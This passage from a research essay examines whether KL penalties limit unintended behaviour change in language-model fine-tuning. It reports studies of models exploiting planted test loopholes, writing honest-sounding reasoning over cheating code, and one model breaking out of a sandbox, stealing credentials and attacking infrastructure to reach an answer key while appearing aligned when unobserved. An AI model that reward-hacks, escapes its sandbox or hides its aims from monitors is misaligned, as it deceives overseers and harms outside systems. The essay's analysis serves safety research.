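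Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty uses the wrong prompts. If $B$ is the range of the old task's reward, $T$ the maximum response length and $\bar D$ the average next-token forward KL on the old task's prompts, then

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\bar D}$$

The KL divergence of a whole response is $T\bar D$, the number of tokens times the average KL per token, so the same average allows more forgetting in longer responses. For 1,000-token responses with rewards from 0 to 1, $\bar D$ must be at most 0.00002 to guarantee that the expected reward falls by no more than 0.1.

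*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) bounds the forgetting in each update by a constant times the KL divergence between successive policies on old prompts. This bound would support limiting each update separately, but it can hold only near a minimum of the old task's loss. Elsewhere, a small step changes the loss in proportion to the step's size and the KL in proportion to its square, so many updates with negligible KL can add up to a large drop in skill on the old task.

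CPO records which weights moved most during earlier tasks and penalises moving them again, without needing old data. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. These results suggest that a weight-based limit can work if it protects the right weights, even though the total size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the image classifier.

### Shorter sentences and mixed languages

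A reward can change a model's style even when it doesn't measure style. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes models trained by GRPO with a length penalty. Without a KL penalty, the models chose the shorter form more than 98% of the time when "that" was optional, at every strength of the length penalty. They still completed the training task, because both forms were valid.

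If the original model omitted the word half the time, the change has a next-token KL of about 0.6 each time the choice arises. With one such choice in every 100 tokens, the KL of a 1,000-token response rises by about 6. A reference penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.05 would then subtract 0.3 from the reward, which is substantial when a correct answer receives 1. A token clip of 0.2 would allow the same change over four updates.

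Language mixing is a more visible problem. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, says that in early runs on mathematics and code, the model's outputs mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and gave an extra reward of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This largely stopped the mixing, but it doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have worked too.

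### When learned cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit rewards in its production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Emergent misalignment is the term for this spread from a narrow behaviour to wider misconduct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a March 2026 replication at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on programming problems with three planted loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them.

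The team trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, at KL penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to exploit the tests at most of these settings, so the penalty did not reliably prevent the exploitation. Its effect on wider misconduct was unclear. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average misconduct rate of 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at 0.02. In a separate sweep with the same style of hint, a 32-billion-parameter model had a rate of 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% at 0.1.

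Results varied widely by chance. In another version of the experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents and trained without a penalty. Two runs with different random seeds scored 65% and 39% on the evaluation that contributed most to the average.

Anthropic later trained a much larger model on 80 production environments that it knew to be exploitable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that, in simulated security tests, this model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader or no opportunity to gain reward through misconduct. A KL measurement on prompts of that kind could therefore miss the behaviour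 entirely.

### Reasoning that does not mention the exploit

Developers often use a reference penalty partly to keep text readable, but readable reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model does. In June 2026, UK AISI trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with and without a KL penalty, using three seeds. The model learned to exploit the tests in each case. With a penalty of 0.02, it more often described an honest attempt at the problem in its reasoning and then wrote code that cheated. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without a penalty to nearly 100% with one.

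The reward depends on the code, so if the model can cheat without reasoning about it, describing the cheat doesn't increase the reward. The penalty for diverging from the original model then pulls the reasoning back towards that model's honest-sounding text. Applying this penalty only to the final output roughly halved the share of unfaithful reasoning. A small penalty for reasoning that another model judged unfaithful almost eliminated it.

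The unit of the KL penalty could also matter. Suppose the original model reasons about cheating in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and cheats in half of those. It also cheats after honest-sounding reasoning in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. The two ways of cheating therefore start with probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0001. Both earn a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.02. A full response-level penalty preserves the ratio between the two probabilities because the rewards are equal, so at the optimum about five in six cheats follow reasoning that mentions cheating.

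A token-level penalty does not penalise the reasoning for making the later code unlikely. Once the model cheats after either kind of reasoning, the penalty pushes the reasoning back towards its original mix, in which 999 of 1,000 attempts sound honest. UK AISI put its penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, so this omission may have contributed to its result. Comparing the two penalties would test this.

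Models whose reasoning described their exploits had misconduct rates about three times as high as models whose reasoning did not. This was true both without a KL penalty and with the penalty plus a reward for faithful reasoning. The penalty's apparent protection therefore seems to depend on the unfaithful reasoning that came with it, and staying close to the reference model was not enough to prevent misconduct. Misconduct may also be harder to detect when the model's reasoning doesn't reveal its aims.

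### A KL penalty in supervised training

The clearest evidence that a KL penalty can prevent misconduct from spreading comes from supervised training. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They compared a KL penalty of 0.1 with mixing in 5% safe examples, selected because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with one run per setting.

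| Training data | Unrelated questions: no defence | KL penalty | Safe examples | Training domain: no defence | KL penalty | Safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by more than 90%, even though the trainer calculated the KL only on training examples. Limiting changes in behaviour on training prompts can therefore also limit changes on other prompts when the same shift in the model causes both.

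The penalty also interfered with learning. In the training domain, the model learned less of the behaviour in the examples. That behaviour was harmful here, but in ordinary fine-tuning it would be what the model is meant to learn. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the operators, accuracy was 30% to 38% without the penalty and 0% to 1% with it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which misconduct spread again after a little training without the penalty.

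Their only reinforcement-learning test measured how the penalty affected accuracy on the trained task, but did not measure whether it limited unintended changes in behaviour. GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it. With 100 test problems and three seeds, the three-point gap could be due to chance.

### A habit on one prompt in a thousand

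Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on one prompt in 1,000, so that it gives a completely different response to those prompts 99.9% of the time. The reference model would have started that response only once in a million attempts, but would then have continued it with the same probabilities as the fine-tuned model. All of the divergence is therefore at the token that begins the new response, where the KL from the reference model is about 13.8.

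Averaged over all prompts, this is 0.014 per response, or 0.000014 per token for 1,000-token responses. The optional "that" added 6 per response, more than 400 times as much. Sampling noise would also hide the habit. If token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average response log-ratio over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.1, seven times the habit's contribution.

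If training leaves out the affected prompts, neither the limits on single updates nor the reference penalty detects the change on them. If training includes them, the result depends on how quickly the habit develops. The next table compares a change made in one update with a gradual change, in which the habit's odds rise by 20% per update over 114 updates. The sudden change is measured on an old response that the model would rarely write after the update.

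| Limit, on an affected prompt | Sudden change | Gradual change, per update |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's token clip, 0.8 to 1.2 | ratio 0.001, outside | 0.83 to 1.2, inside |
| Largest next-token KL, 0.05 | 6.9, outside | at most 0.004, inside |
| GSPO's range, 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 0.993, outside | 0.9998 to 1.0002, inside |
| KL from the reference model | 13.8 | 13.8 in total |

Gradual change can be measured in full only against the reference model. A penalty on KL divergence from that model can work even when the average divergence over all prompts is small, because the reward for the habit is averaged over the same prompts. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty for the habit is 0.69 on each affected prompt. If the habit earns an extra reward of 1 on those prompts, the best policy uses it 99.8% of the time, compared with only 2.2% when $\beta$ is 0.1. A cap or alarm on average KL is much weaker,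 since common changes in wording can use up the whole allowance.

Measuring KL on a separate set of prompts would help if the set included affected prompts. A random set of 1,000 would include at least one affected prompt 63% of the time, and a set of 3,000 would 95% of the time. Developers would need to inspect the largest values as well as the average. Under the same noise assumption, the ordinary spread in 1,000-token responses is 3.2, and a log-ratio of 13.8 is more than four times that. In 10,000-token responses the spread is 10, so the habit would be hard to distinguish from noise.

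Developers could save the original model's responses to such prompts and check how much probability the trained model assigns to them, without generating new text. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses a similar method to measure forward KL on tasks the model should retain. The prompts should include visible graders, access to tools and opportunities to cheat, since the large Anthropic model misbehaved only under such conditions. People or another model would still have to read the responses with high KL, because a harmless change of format can raise KL as much as sabotage does.

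### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains models on the same reward, to the same gain in reward, under different units and then measures their behaviour outside the training distribution. Such an experiment could start from one model and use coding tasks with known loopholes. Separate runs would limit updates by token, next-token distribution or whole response, with several seeds and the other controls of a fair stability test. Another set of runs would keep one of these limits and add a reference penalty, calculated per token or over the whole response.

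Researchers should compare checkpoints with the same gain in measured reward and record how much of that gain came from genuine solutions. Otherwise, a limit could appear to prevent unintended changes simply because the model learned less. They would then test whether each checkpoint retains the model's old skills, mixes languages, gives reasoning that matches its code, and behaves the same with and without a visible grader.
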